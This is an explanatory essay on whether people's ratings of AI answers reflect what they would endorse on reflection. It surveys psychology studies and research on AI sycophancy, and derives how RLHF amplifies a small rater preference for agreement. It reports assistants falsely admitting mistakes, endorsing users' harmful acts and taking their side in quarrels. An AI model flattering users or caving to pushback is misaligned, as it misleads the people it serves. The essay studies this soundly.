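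People can also choose in advance, before they face temptation. In *Mixing Virtue and Vice* (1999), Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman let people choose from 24 films, some highbrow, like *Schindler's List*, and others easy entertainment. Fewer than half chose a highbrow film to watch that day, but when they chose in advance, about 63 per cent picked one for the second viewing and 71 per cent for the third.

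*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) found a similar conflict in four months of records from an online DVD rental company. Customers kept documentaries and other worthy films longer than action films, presumably because they put off watching them. The difference shrank as customers gained experience with the service.

The highbrow choice may not be the considered one. Someone choosing a film for next week is free of tonight's tiredness and may see more clearly what she would be glad to have watched. But she may well be tired next week too, and choosing a demanding film for then takes no effort now. Some customers may have ordered documentaries because they liked to think of themselves as people who watch documentaries. Rental records don't show which films people were glad to have seen, and the gap may have narrowed either because experienced customers became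 better at sitting down to a documentary or because they stopped ordering the ones they would never watch.

The same doubt applies to what people say they want from an AI assistant. Suppose a user writes in a survey that she wants blunt criticism, then presses thumbs-down when she gets it. Her survey answer may not be the truer one, even though she was calmer when she gave it.

### Explaining a taste for jam

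Asking people to explain their preferences can make their ratings less reliable, as Wilson and Schooler (1991) found in *Thinking too much*. They had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic, their choice of university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for students who gave reasons and 0.55 for the others, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

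Wilson and Schooler got a similar result when 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating every feature seems to have made good and bad courses look more alike.

Their explanation is that people are bad at knowing what drives their tastes. When someone has to give reasons, she mentions whatever is easy to put into words and sounds sensible, such as how chunky the jam is. She then adjusts her opinion to match, even if chunkiness had little to do with her first reaction.

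In The MIT Press Reader, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise doubts about the jam study. Most of the students tasted all five jams before they wrote any reasons, so they may have mixed up the jams or remembered only the obvious features. In an earlier version, five students who wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to prove anything. Students' ratings also fitted their stated reasons well, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent.

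A more basic problem is that people need not share the experts' taste in jam. Wilson accepted this, and in a later experiment he had people judge their own choices. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone rated the posters and then, with the experimenter out of the room, picked one to take home.

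Ninety-five per cent of the students who hadn't given reasons took a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. The researchers telephoned the students about 25 days later and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. On a combined, standardised scale, students who had given reasons scored 0.26 below average and the others 0.26 above. The two groups had liked their chosen posters about equally before taking them home.

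In their written reasons, the students said about twice as many good things as bad about the humorous posters, but their comments on the paintings were more evenly split, even though students who didn't have to explain themselves clearly liked the paintings better. Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons temporarily changed the students' opinions, and that their usual taste returned once the poster was on the wall.

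This explanation doesn't fit all of the results. If giving reasons did harm only by pushing students towards the cats, those who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy as those who took one without giving reasons. Instead, they scored below average, at −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the other group. There were only 14 of them, so the difference may be chance, but thinking about reasons may also make people enjoy a choice less without changing it.

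Both experiments were small, and nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of either. But a related study by Nalini Ambady found that people who had to give reasons judged teachers from short video clips less accurately. Wilson and colleagues expected giving reasons to do little harm when the plausible reasons for liking something are also the real ones, as with a can opener. The effect in their own study was strongest among students who had taken few art courses. They also cite evidence that people can focus on how they feel about something, without explaining it, and keep their original opinion.

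Popular accounts are less careful. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, in a teaching video based on the jam experiment, say that people mostly have no idea why they feel the way they do. Others have taken such studies as support for trusting the unconscious. In one well-known experiment, 60 per cent of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a few minutes of anagrams, but only 25 per cent did after thinking the choice over. The MIT Press Reader reports that in a later experiment with almost 400 people, distracting people didn't help them choose better. Having to give reasons can harm a judgement, but it doesn't follow that people should stop thinking about their choices.

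### Defending a choice one did not make

People will even give reasons for choices they never made. In a 2005 study, *Failure to Detect Mismatches between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed over the chosen photograph so that the participant could explain the choice. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, an effect the researchers called *choice blindness*. Many of those who missed a swap described what they liked about the face in front of them, sometimes mentioning features that the face they had chosen did not have.

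For *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a supermarket stall and asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams and to smell two teas. Each container had a lid at both ends and a partition in the middle, so an experimenter could turn it over and serve the other product. After shoppers picked a favourite, the experimenter asked them to try it again and explain their choice, but served them the one they had turned down. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

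Misleading people about what they chose can change their later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants a face they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. When participants chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick the one they had originally rejected. Explaining why they like something may make people like it more.

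Choice blindness works best on weak preferences. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) jokingly offer cake versus death as a choice where people do have a stable preference. A peer commentary published with Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) makes a similar point about an older experiment, in which shoppers chose between identical stockings and credited their choice to the quality of the material. Because the stockings were identical, any reason the shoppers gave was bound to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how well people explain their choices when they do have a good reason.

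Companies that train AI assistants might therefore hesitate to ask every rater for a written explanation. Raters who must explain before they score may start to favour the chatbot answer whose merits are easiest to name, such as clear headings or extra detail. If they explain afterwards, the explanation can't change the score, but it may not give the real reason for it. A rater who has forgotten which of two similar answers she preferred could probably defend either.

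Reasons are much more useful when somebody else can check them. If a rater writes that an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, others can check the dose, whatever first put her off the answer. It would make sense to record the score first, then ask for a list of factual errors and omissions, preferably from someone who knows the subject.

### Does a better-informed self have authority?

Brandt and Railton defer to the judgement of someone who knows far more than any real person. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asked whether this person could exist. To compare two lives properly, she would have to know what living each one is like, but some lives depend on ignorance of others. A person with vivid memories of a dozen other lives can't experience life as someone who grows up Amish with little idea of the alternatives does. Sobel considered having the informed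 self live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember everything at the end. He doubted that this would give her a single, stable point of view from which to compare them.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned whether people should listen to a version of themselves who had lived through many lives. She argued that the experience would change someone's character as well as her beliefs. Suppose a shy woman is happy in her small town. With the memories of a hundred bolder lives, she might find the town unbearably dull and want her old self to leave. The shy woman could reasonably ask why she should care what someone so different wants for her.

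Both objections are stronger against complete information than against ordinary fact-finding. A shopper who learns that her television doesn't display 8K is recognisably the same shopper, and the correction helps her get the 8K set she was already trying to buy. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel himself later defended a role for information, arguing that someone who wants a thing because of a false idea of it has not really formed a view of the thing as it is.

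Partial information is riskier than this reply suggests, though. A patient who learns about a drug's side effects, but not how rare they are, may judge the drug less accurately than she did before. Each new fact won't necessarily improve her choice, even if she would choose well with all of them.

Economists who want to steer people towards better choices often treat what a person would choose with full attention, information and self-control as her true preference. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected that this treats people as perfectly rational agents stuck inside faulty psychological shells. They imagined SuperReasoner, who has unlimited powers of reasoning, choosing between foods in a cafeteria. He might want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He hasn't reasoned badly in either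 case, so correcting his reasoning won't reveal which he truly prefers.

Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that an adviser can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. The adviser only has to ask what the person would choose without a particular mistake, and treat the answer as evidence of what is good for that person. Economists also look for narrower signs that someone could have chosen better. Sprenger (2026) lists several, including misunderstandings of how actions lead to consequences, conditions that impair understanding, and inconsistent choices.

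Nielsen and Rehbeck's results partly support both sides. In nearly half the conflicts, people found a mistake and fixed it to their own satisfaction, which is hard to explain if there was nothing to correct. But in more than a third, they saw the conflict and left it unresolved. Perhaps they didn't care enough to change anything, or had no consistent preference. For ratings of AI answers, this suggests letting raters correct their own ratings and accepting that some will have no settled view.

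### When does the final judgement fall?

Even someone who trusts later judgements has to say how much later. *Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 paper that judges a course of events by a person's preferences at the end of it, turns this idea into a formula. It writes τ for the whole course of events, including changes in what the person believes and wants, and θ_T for her preferences at the final time, T. An assistant's behaviour is acceptable only if

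D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

D measures how dissatisfied she is at time T with what happened. It is high if, by then, she would prefer some readily available change to the course of events. The designer chooses how much dissatisfaction, ε, to tolerate.

Suppose an assistant encourages a man to leave a steady job and open a café. After a month he is delighted. After a year he is exhausted and would undo the decision if he could, and after five years he is proud of the café. The formula leaves T unspecified, and the assistant passes if T is one month or five years but fails if T is one year.

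A later judgement isn't always a better guide, because the assistant has had more time to shape what the shopper wants. *Constructive Alignment* therefore makes reflective endorsement only one of several conditions. Others require the person's beliefs to stay grounded, limit manipulation, and prevent the assistant from setting short-term wants against longer-term values. The chatbot that talked the shopper out of caring about resolution could still fail the manipulation condition, even if he endorsed the result on reflection.

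Another possibility is to avoid picking a date and consider every set of preferences the person might come to have. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a rule from Carroll and colleagues that permits only behaviour at least as good as doing nothing under all of those preferences. The man's bad year alone would rule out the café. Almost any advice worth giving will look bad to some possible future self, so an assistant that followed the rule would often give no advice.

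### What researchers can measure

Researchers can ask a person to judge again and see whether she changes her mind. Before asking, they could give her more facts, show her how things turned out, wait a while, or have her explain her reasons. These procedures may not all lead her to the same judgement.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a single company's shares, and it drily recommends a fund that spreads the risk. She was hoping for excitement and gives the answer three stars out of five. If a researcher then shows her how often single shares collapse, she may raise her rating to five. If she instead follows the advice and the company's shares triple, she may lower it to two, although the advice was sound when she got it. If she rates the answer again after a month with no news of the shares, she may have forgotten most of it and judge it by whether she remembers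 it as friendly. If she has to explain her rating on the spot, she might give four stars for the tidy list of options, which had nothing to do with her first reaction.

Each procedure therefore suits a different problem. Facts help when a rater didn't know something she could have learned at the time. Outcomes are better for testing whether advice works, but one person's outcome may be luck, so researchers need to average over many people. A delay lets a passing mood fade, and reasons can reveal checkable errors.

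Real studies often combine a delay with knowledge of the outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users for follow-up ratings after they have acted on a chatbot's answer, because a single early rating can miss later changes of mind.

Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning raters to get new facts, see an outcome, wait, or write down their reasons, and having everyone score the same answer twice. They would also need a group that rates the answer again straight away. People often give different scores to the same thing for no particular reason, and without that group, researchers could easily mistake this variation for the effect of reflection.

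## Do people rate agreeable answers above better ones?

People sometimes rate agreeable answers above better ones. Most choose a well-explained correction over a persuasive falsehood, though less reliably when the facts are obscure. When they ask an AI about their own quarrels, they tend to rate it higher if it takes their side. It is harder to say whether they would regret those ratings, because researchers have rarely asked people to rate the same answer twice.

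### A small lean towards agreement

Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants in 2023 and found that they agreed with users too readily. The assistants gave an argument warmer feedback when the user claimed to like it and harsher feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The researchers also asked whether people's own choices had rewarded this behaviour, which still matters even though companies have since replaced these models.

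They took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had published, in which people had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 then judged each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was better written, more truthful, or closer to the user's beliefs and preferences. For each feature, φ is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are level. The researchers fitted the formula

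P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where each weight α measures how much a feature helps an answer to win when the other features are level. Developers use the same rule to fit a reward model, but here the score is a sum of features with names. The formula correctly predicted about 71 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, nearly as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

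Agreeing with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. People also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise alike, the more agreeable one would win at most about 56 times in 100. In a reward model, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 between the two answers' scores. This preference is small, but training can enlarge it.

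Some of this preference for agreement is probably harmless. The researchers had GPT-4 judge which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and that includes more than flattery. A dinner recipe without meat, for example, suits a vegetarian's preferences. Users are also often right, in which case an accurate answer will agree with them. The analysis shows that people like agreement, but it can't show which kinds they would endorse on reflection.

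### When agreeing means stating a falsehood

A user might tell an assistant that people use only a tenth of their brains and ask it to comment. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three kinds of answer to them. One only told the user that the belief was wrong, another also explained why, and the third agreed with the user. The third was unusually persuasive because the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and used a reward model to find the strongest.

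The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a false answer above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because the false answer was fuller. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but the false answer still outscored it 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The researchers also showed people the false answer and the explained correction side by side, with five people judging each pair. The judges tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so they had to decide which answer sounded right.

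None of these raters was the user who held the misconception, so they had no belief of their own to defend and nobody was flattering them. The experiment therefore measures how well people spot a persuasive falsehood more than how much they enjoy being agreed with. Raters might do worse if they already believed the claim, and would presumably do better if they could look it up.

### Taking the user's side

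In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call *social sycophancy*, in which an AI affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. This can happen on questions where there is often nothing to look up, such as whether the user treated his sister badly. An AI can also affirm a user while contradicting him. If he says "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects his claim but still flatters him.

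The researchers first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. The models included some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and openly available ones from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48 per cent more than human advisers did. The human advisers, who were Reddit users and professional columnists, endorsed it 39 per cent of the time. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether the 48 per cent is a gap in percentage points, which would put the models' rate at 87 per cent, or a proportional increase, which would put it at about 58 per cent.

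Another set of prompts came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers had been voted at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. Finally, the researchers collected 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47 per cent of these.

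These rates need some care because they count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and the typical model did either for just 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that models still endorsed more than humans did when vaguer replies were included. The Reddit result is also hard to interpret on its own, since a model that answered at random would have cleared about half the writers too. Retelling each dispute from the other person's side and checking whether the model clears both people would show whether it was flattering them or just judging badly.

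### How people rated an AI that approved of them

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, each participant imagined having written one of four Reddit posts about problems such as household chores or trouble with relatives. Reddit users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's replies had cleared them. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a disapproving one that made the Reddit reply's arguments in GPT-4o's style. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions about the situation and the advice.

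In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as leaving somebody out or meddling in somebody else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o in a live chat of eight turns. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the model. They had secretly instructed one to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

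The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on average after approval than after disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | Imagined conflict, with advice labelled human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
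| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who got approval felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They rated the advice about 9 per cent higher and had somewhat more trust in the model's competence and honesty. In their messages to the other person, three-quarters of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an approving one.

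Approval swayed people about as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't reduce its effect on their view of the conflict, although they thought better of the same words when they believed a human had written them.

Each participant saw only one reply, so these scores resemble a user's thumbs-up more than a choice between two answers. The approving replies might have done worse in a side-by-side comparison, because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

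### Was the approving answer worse?

A preference for approval is a problem only if the approving answer was worse, and the live experiment can't show whether it was. The researchers didn't know who had been right in these conflicts, and they had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. They had also instructed the disapproving model to find fault whatever the person told it. If a woman had good reason to leave a rude colleague out of a party, she was right to give a low rating to an AI that insisted she had behaved immorally.

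The experiment also had no neutral version for comparison because, according to Cheng and colleagues, people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral version, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from people enjoying approval and how much from people resenting unfair criticism.

The imagined conflicts are better in this respect, because the disapproving reply rested on an argument that other people had found convincing. But the researchers picked posts on which GPT-4o and Reddit disagreed, and those may be harder to judge than most. Reddit voters also heard only one side of each quarrel, and they may be harsher than a friend or a counsellor would be.

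Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned Cheng and colleagues' method in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes him questioning the human baselines, the highly rated online comments and expert replies they used for comparison. In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect. They pointed out that users treat the same AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

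This reply is fair, but it concedes a lot. Somebody who wants help wording a difficult email to her landlord may not want a verdict on whether she should send it. The *Science* paper reports that its findings held up when paid online workers replaced Reddit users as the judges, so the habits of one forum don't explain them. The findings still depend on treating the majority's view of a quarrel as correct.

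### A gentle manner

Developers' training data also contains signs that raters like validation. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier study of social sycophancy led by Cheng, compared the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation, such as telling the user that her feelings made sense, and more indirect language, such as suggestions instead of instructions.

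Preferred and rejected answers did not differ, however, in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem or recommended indirect action. If a man asks how to make his lazy wife do more around the house, an answer that accepts his framing assumes she is lazy. Raters in these datasets seem to have rewarded a gentle manner, which people generally value in friends too, without particularly rewarding answers that accepted the user's version of events.

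The study compared the two groups of answers without adjusting for other traits that accompany validation, and these could explain part of the difference. Length is an obvious candidate, since a longer answer has more room for sympathy.

### Longer answers

About two-thirds of those requests came from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people in 35 countries talked to 21 models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM as a whole. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening question, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers used 29,347 answers, scored by 1,396 people, to see which features went with a higher score when the person and the question stayed the same.

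Length had the largest effect of any feature measured. An answer one standard deviation longer, roughly the typical difference in length between answers to the same question, scored 5.56 points higher after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote it. Scores rose 3.69 points for the same increase in relevance to the question and 1.93 points for lists and headings. They fell 2.14 points for refusals and phrases such as "as an AI".

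Stock phrases of praise and validation, such as "great question" or "thank you for sharing", added only 0.09 points. This suggests that a chatbot gains little from adding compliments to its answers, at least with people like these. The result is compatible with *ELEPHANT*, which looked only at personal problems and used a language model to recognise sympathy in any wording. Users have little use for sympathy when they ask about immigration policy, and a stock phrase may not be enough for someone whose marriage is failing.

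Preferring longer answers may be reasonable. Half the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, and a length limit cut some off mid-sentence, so a longer answer may well have been more useful. In their written comments, at least 24 per cent of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, while 7 per cent asked for shorter ones. Chen and colleagues found these requests with a set of rules that missed many indirect ones, so the true shares are probably higher.

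The comments also matched the ratings. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight when rating answers in their other conversations, as one would expect if the comments were sincere.

Worryingly, people may have taken length as a sign of other qualities. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and as covering more points of view, but nobody independently checked whether they were. A man who wants accurate pension advice might pick the longer answer because it seems better informed. He would then have reason to change his mind if it turned out to be no more accurate than the shorter one, whereas someone who picked it simply because he likes detail would not.

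### What people say they want

Before their first conversation, PRISM participants scored how important various qualities in an AI were to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factual, informative answers 88.7, but reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54.2. The survey had no question about length.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such priorities predicted ratings. They first used simple measures of each quality, such as counting numbers and capitalised words like names to estimate how factual an answer was. People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give detectably more weight to the matching measure in their ratings. This could mean that people don't know what they want.

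The result changed when the researchers measured the same qualities by how other participants had perceived each model. People who put more emphasis on a quality such as creativity did give higher ratings to models that others had found creative. The average effect was 0.93 rating points, compared with 0.08 for the text measures. Much of the apparent gap between what people said they valued and how they rated models had come from poor measurement, since a count of names and numbers is a weak measure of whether an answer is informative.

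This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to show that people's ratings conflict with their values. A mismatch may mean that the rater lacks self-knowledge, or only that the researcher measured the wrong thing. But the other participants' impressions can be biased too. If everyone mistakes length for knowledge, they will all think a wordy model is well informed, and those who value facts will rate it highly because of that mistake.

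Asking people for their reasons wouldn't easily reveal this. After each conversation, participants scored how much each quality had influenced their choice. These scores closely followed how well they thought the chosen answer did on that quality, but had very little to do with its length. Like the students who explained their taste in jam, they gave sensible reasons. The survey didn't let them name length as a reason, but its influence would have been easy to miss anyway.

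### Agreement before any ratings

Even if people reward agreement, their ratings may not be the main reason that AI models are so agreeable. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced sycophancy through the training of three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage. Their three tests covered caving in to a user's objections on maths and medical questions, echoing a user's opinions, and social sycophancy.

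After training on example answers, every model already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in most of the others. Sharma and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning.

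This shifts some of the responsibility from raters to the developers who choose the example answers. The study measured what models do, not what people like, so it doesn't show that raters are indifferent to flattery. Whoever wrote or selected the examples may also have favoured pleasing ones. And a company that relies heavily on its own users' thumbs-up ratings could get different results from those of the three recipes Yang and colleagues examined.

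### Would people stand by these ratings?

A person may want validation and still approve of having received it years later. Suppose a woman snaps at her brother at their father's funeral and tells a chatbot about it that night. A kind reply that doesn't bring up her faults may be the best one, and she would be right to rate it highly. If she wanted to know whether to apologise, and the chatbot told her not to bother because that would please her, the same rating would be much harder to defend. The two replies might be worded identically, so a researcher would have to know why she asked to judge whether the high rating was justified.

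The experiment on misconceptions shows the clearest conflict between ratings and what people would endorse on reflection. People who ask a factual question nearly always want a true answer, and the PRISM survey suggests they value one highly. A rater who chose the false answer because she couldn't check it would presumably change her choice on learning the truth. Sharma and colleagues didn't ask raters to reconsider, but the assumption is safe here.

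Ratings of advice about quarrels are more doubtful. Many participants described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they seem to have valued it partly for an impartiality it didn't have. If they had learned that it was instructed to take their side, they would have had good reason to rate it lower. But according to the 2025 version of the paper, people praised the disapproving AI's objectivity about as often, and its instructions were just as one-sided. Both groups might have lowered their ratings, and nobody knows which would have lowered them more.

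The drop in willingness to apologise does harm, but much of it falls on the other person in the quarrel. A man who never apologises to his sister may be content with that, and would then endorse the advice on reflection even though it served her badly. But if he would have wanted to apologise and the AI talked him out of it, his later contentment would be weak evidence that the advice was what he would endorse on reflection.

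Cheng and colleagues could have tested this by asking for the ratings again at the end of the live experiment, after they told every participant whether the AI had been set up to agree or disagree and that its stance was not a real judgement of them. Neither version of the paper reports a second set of ratings. The earlier version suggests that people's preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy, as they would on learning that a friend's praise was insincere, but leaves the question to future research.

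## How does training enlarge a small bias in ratings?

If raters prefer agreement even slightly, training can produce an assistant that agrees nearly every time, without anyone making a mistake. This is because training raises the assistant's average score rather than matching how often people choose each kind of answer. If an agreeable answer wins 55 comparisons in 100, it scores higher on average than the alternative, so the assistant scores best by giving it every time the question comes up.

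### From 55 per cent to 98

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that she thinks it does. The assistant can give an agreeable answer, which tells her she is right, or a corrective one, which tells her accurately that muscle can't turn into fat. Before preference training, it gives each answer half the time. When raters compare the two, 55 per cent prefer the agreeable one.

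For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π, meaning the assistant's distribution over answers, that maximises

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_base).

Here y is an answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it, averaged over the answers that the trained assistant would write. π_base is the base policy, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and β is the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

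π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The left-hand side is the probability that the trained assistant gives answer y to prompt x, and π_base(y | x) is that probability before training. The term exp(r(x, y)/β) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power r(x, y)/β. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results.

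With two equally likely answers, it is easy to see where this comes from. Moving a little probability from the corrective answer to the agreeable one gains the difference between their scores. It also adds to the penalty, by almost nothing at first and then by more as the shares become unequal. Once the agreeable answer has a share of p, each further small step costs β × ln(p / (1 − p)) per unit of probability moved. The best place to stop is where a step costs exactly what it gains:

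ln(p / (1 − p)) = (r_agreeable − r_corrective) / β.

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 55 per cent preference gives a score gap of about 0.20. The rest is arithmetic.

| β | Odds of agreeing | Agreeable answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the assistant agrees exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. At β = 0.1, the assistant's odds of agreeing equal the raters' odds of preferring agreement, raised to the tenth power. These values of β are only illustrations, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

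Coca-Cola's blind tasters also split 55 to 45, and the company switched everyone to the new recipe. At β = 0.05, the assistant would similarly give the majority's preferred response almost every time, so the 45 per cent of raters who preferred the correction would see it about one time in fifty.

The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed before training. If it had agreed only 10 per cent of the time, it would agree 45 per cent of the time after training at β = 0.1. Starting from 1 per cent, it would reach 7 per cent. An answer that the base policy never gives would still have a probability of zero, however highly raters would have scored it.

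The example is simplified. A real assistant can write countless answers, which differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as in agreement. The example also assumes that the reward model has learned the 55 per cent exactly, though real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and that training reaches the exact solution, though real training stops short of it. In practice, changing how the assistant answers one question also affects how it answers others.

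### Which way the assistant drifts

With many possible answers, some agreeable ones score well and others badly, so one needs a way to add them up. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general rule. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for a given prompt,

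change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. (The paper's β is 1/β here.) The covariance is taken over answers from the base policy, because training can only make an assistant's existing answers more or less likely. If agreeable answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, training makes them more common.

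When training is gentle, meaning that β is large, the rule becomes simpler. If p is the share of agreeable answers before training, the change is roughly

p × (1 − p) × (average score of agreeable answers − average score of corrective answers) / β.

For the question about muscle, with β = 1, this formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05, which is the five points in the table. At β = 0.1 it gives 50 points, well above the true 38, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the change under harder training.

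The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the assistant is equally likely to give either answer and close to zero when it almost always gives the same one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification. That conclusion seems too strong if developers train hard enough, because at β = 0.05 an assistant that agreed 1 per cent of the time before training would agree 36 per cent of the time afterwards.

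### When agreement falls instead

By the same rule, if raters reliably reward accurate corrections, corrective answers score higher and training makes the assistant less sycophantic.

We can't tell whether training will increase or reduce agreement just by counting how often raters prefer it. Suppose nine out of ten agreeable answers are plausible and each beats the correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons, but the absurd answer's very low score pulls the average score of agreeable answers below that of the correction. Very gentle training would slightly reduce agreement, mainly by removing the absurd answer. But at β = 1, the plausible falsehoods would become common enough to raise agreement from 50 to 57 per cent.

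The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeable answer scores moderately well, while most corrections score badly and a few score very well. Suppose agreeable answers score 1, 95 per cent of corrections score 0, and the rest score 3. An assistant that starts out agreeing half the time then agrees 58 per cent of the time after lighter training (β = 1), but only 26 per cent after harder training (β = 0.5). Harder training puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers, which here are corrections. A developer who tests a lightly trained version of an assistant may therefore misjudge how a heavily trained version will behave.

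### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured this on factual questions to which they added pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess or the challenge "Are you sure?". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

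The agreeable answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant than when she offered a guess.

These figures may exaggerate the preference for agreement. The two sets of instructions probably produced different styles, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging or less hesitant tone. They also didn't adjust for length. One of their questions is about the assistant's favourite colour, where there isn't much to correct.

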